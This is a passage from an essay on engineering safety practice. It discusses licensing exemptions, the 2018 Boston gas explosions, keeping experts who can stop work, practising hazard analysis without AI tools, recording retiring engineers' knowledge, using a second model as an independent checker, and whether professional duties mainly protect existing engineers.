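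Most US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from these rules, so the people who design an emergency brake usually need no licence. A similar exemption for utilities drew criticism after gas explosions near Boston killed one person in September 2018. A gas company had replaced an old pipe without first moving the lines that sensed its pressure. When workers disconnected the pipe, the pressure in it fell, and the control system responded by forcing too much gas into people's homes.

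The company's plan left out the step of moving the sensing lines, and an exemption meant that no licensed engineer had to approve it. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended ending the exemption, and Massachusetts did so. A licensed engineer might still have missed the omission. The company department that knew about the sensing lines hadn't reviewed the plan. Knowledge of this particular system probably mattered more than a licence.

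### Keeping experts who can say no

The rules leave companies a lot of freedom, so much depends on the safeguards they choose. The most obvious safeguard is to keep a core of experts with authority to stop work. The Columbia investigators recommended a similar arrangement for NASA, with a technical authority that had its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. After the Nimrod inquiry, the UK created a separate military aviation regulator. Ford took its experienced reviewers off the production schedule for the same reason. The support for this safeguard comes from investigators' advice and one company's experience, and nobody has tested it in a controlled trial.

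For a large manufacturer, the cost of employing specialists is modest compared with the possible losses. Assuming Ford's 350 specialists cost $200,000 each a year, they cost $70 million in total. Ford's recalls were costing $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, so reducing that by about 1.5% would cover the cost of the specialists. This calculation doesn't show that they have achieved that reduction. Even one such specialist would be expensive for a start-up with eight employees.

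A company also has to decide how many experts to keep. ONR expects operators to identify essential work that depends on a single person and to plan for that person's departure. If each expert has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that a lone expert leaves within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If three experts decide independently, the chance that all three leave in that time is 0.41³, or about 7%. It would be higher if one poor pay round or a competitor's offer could persuade all three to go.

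Authority is less useful if years of approving drafts have made the experts worse at recognising when to stop a project.

### Practising without the tool

US rules make practice part of an airline pilot's job. To carry passengers, a pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots in a simulator to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings.

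There is some evidence that practice helps. In 2016 Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots in simulators and found that recent practice predicted the precision of their manual flying better than total flight experience did. The pilots weren't randomly assigned to practise, so other differences between them could have contributed. The study also measured manual control, not the thinking that hazard analysis requires.

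An engineering version could add fairly little time. Suppose a team does ten analyses a year, and Siddique's illustrative tool cuts each from 40 hours to 24. If the team does one of the ten without the tool, the total rises by about 7%, from 240 hours to 256, which is still 36% less than the 400 hours needed to do all ten by hand. If the team also runs the tool separately on that one system, it can compare the two hazard lists and see some of what each misses.

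Nobody knows whether one analysis a year is enough to maintain the skill, but it is almost certainly not enough for a beginner to acquire it. A company could have juniors do most of their early analyses by hand and reduce the share as they improve, although it would lose much of the saving on juniors, where it expected to save the most. An unaided exercise also needs feedback, either from a senior engineer or from planted faults, because engineers can't learn from missing a hazard if they never find out they missed it.

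### Writing down what experts know

Ford's veterans left before anybody could use their knowledge to improve its tools. Recording engineers' knowledge before they leave seems an obvious solution, and a language model could make the records easier to search. Interviewing ten retiring engineers for 40 hours each would take 400 hours of their time, far less than one of them would work in another year.

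Experts leave out a lot when they describe their work. In a 2014 study by Sullivan and colleagues, surgeons explaining an emergency airway procedure omitted about half of the actions and nearly three quarters of the decisions that appeared in a fuller account, which researchers had compiled through structured interviews. The surgeons had made some of the omitted decisions so often that they no longer noticed making them.

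Structured interviews recover more of this knowledge, so a company should ask engineers about specific past failures instead of asking them to write down everything they know. Asking "Which recalls did you see coming?" will probably produce more useful answers than asking "What are the hazards of brakes?" The interviewer needs to know something about brakes to ask good follow-up questions, which is another reason to hold the interviews before most of the experts have left.

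Records are a useful supplement to experts but a poor replacement for them, because even a good record covers only the products the expert has worked on. A future engineer can learn from it about the lost radar setting in Paccar's trucks, but it won't show how a new camera will affect an old filter.

### Different checkers for different errors

A company can also use one tool to write an analysis and another to check it. If using a different model halved the 10% blind spot in the earlier example, the share of faults that escape three checks would fall from 10.7% to 5.8% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008). A second model costs very little to run, so this is worth doing even if the gain is smaller.

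The gain may well be smaller, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared several hundred language models' answers to test questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors. Answering multiple-choice questions differs from analyzing hazards, but the finding suggests that a second model may not be a fully independent check.

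A person who hasn't seen the draft, or a program that works in a completely different way, is likely to differ more from the tool than another model does. For example, a program can search every possible state of a brake controller for forbidden combinations, although someone has to specify those combinations.

### Do these duties just protect existing engineers?

Engineers who write rules for their own profession have an interest in the result. NSPE, for example, represents licensed professionals, who benefit when only they can sign a document. A 2015 White House report on licensing across many US occupations found that it raises prices and that most studies showed no improvement in quality or safety. Few of those studies covered engineering, where a mistake may take years to appear, but their findings are a good reason not to assume that a professional requirement makes the public safer.

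The duties may also make useful safety work unaffordable. In Siddique's example, an engineer who has 40 hours and starts the analysis before seeing the tool's output finds 90% of hazards with the tool's help, while an engineer who spends 24 hours reviewing the tool's draft finds 68%. If a rule requires the first method, and more than 24% (1 − 68/90) of the small companies that would have used the second do no analysis instead, the rule reduces the total number of hazards found. This matters most for products that companies can legally sell without a formal analysis.

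People have argued for years about whether nuclear regulation adds too much to the cost of reactors. A 2025 UK government review attributed part of the high cost of building them to overly complex regulation. The government accepted the review's proposals, which will change how the UK grants site licences and who grants them, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. When licensing costs prevent a reactor from being built, its accident risk is avoided, but the coal or gas plant that runs in its place harms people through air pollution.

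However, some of the costs that critics attribute to safety rules would exist without them. Hasan and colleagues argue that generative tools look simple to the user because they move complexity to data management, compliance and specialised staff. A company that saves money by skipping this work leaves part of the safety analysis undone, and drivers or patients may bear the consequences.

Making the duty stricter where the hazard is greater would answer part of the objection. ONR already allows a simpler process for changing staff at lower-hazard sites. A small company making warehouse robots might share an independent expert with five other companies, while a reactor operator would keep its own.

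The objection is strongest against rules that protect a fixed number of jobs whatever the tools can do. A direct comparison like the Swedish mammography trial is a better basis for deciding how many experts to keep. Nuclear Licence Condition 36 allows this approach, since an operator may cut experts if it can justify the change. An operator replacing its hazard analysts would need evidence that the tool and the remaining staff find as many hazards as the old team did. No company has yet published such evidence.
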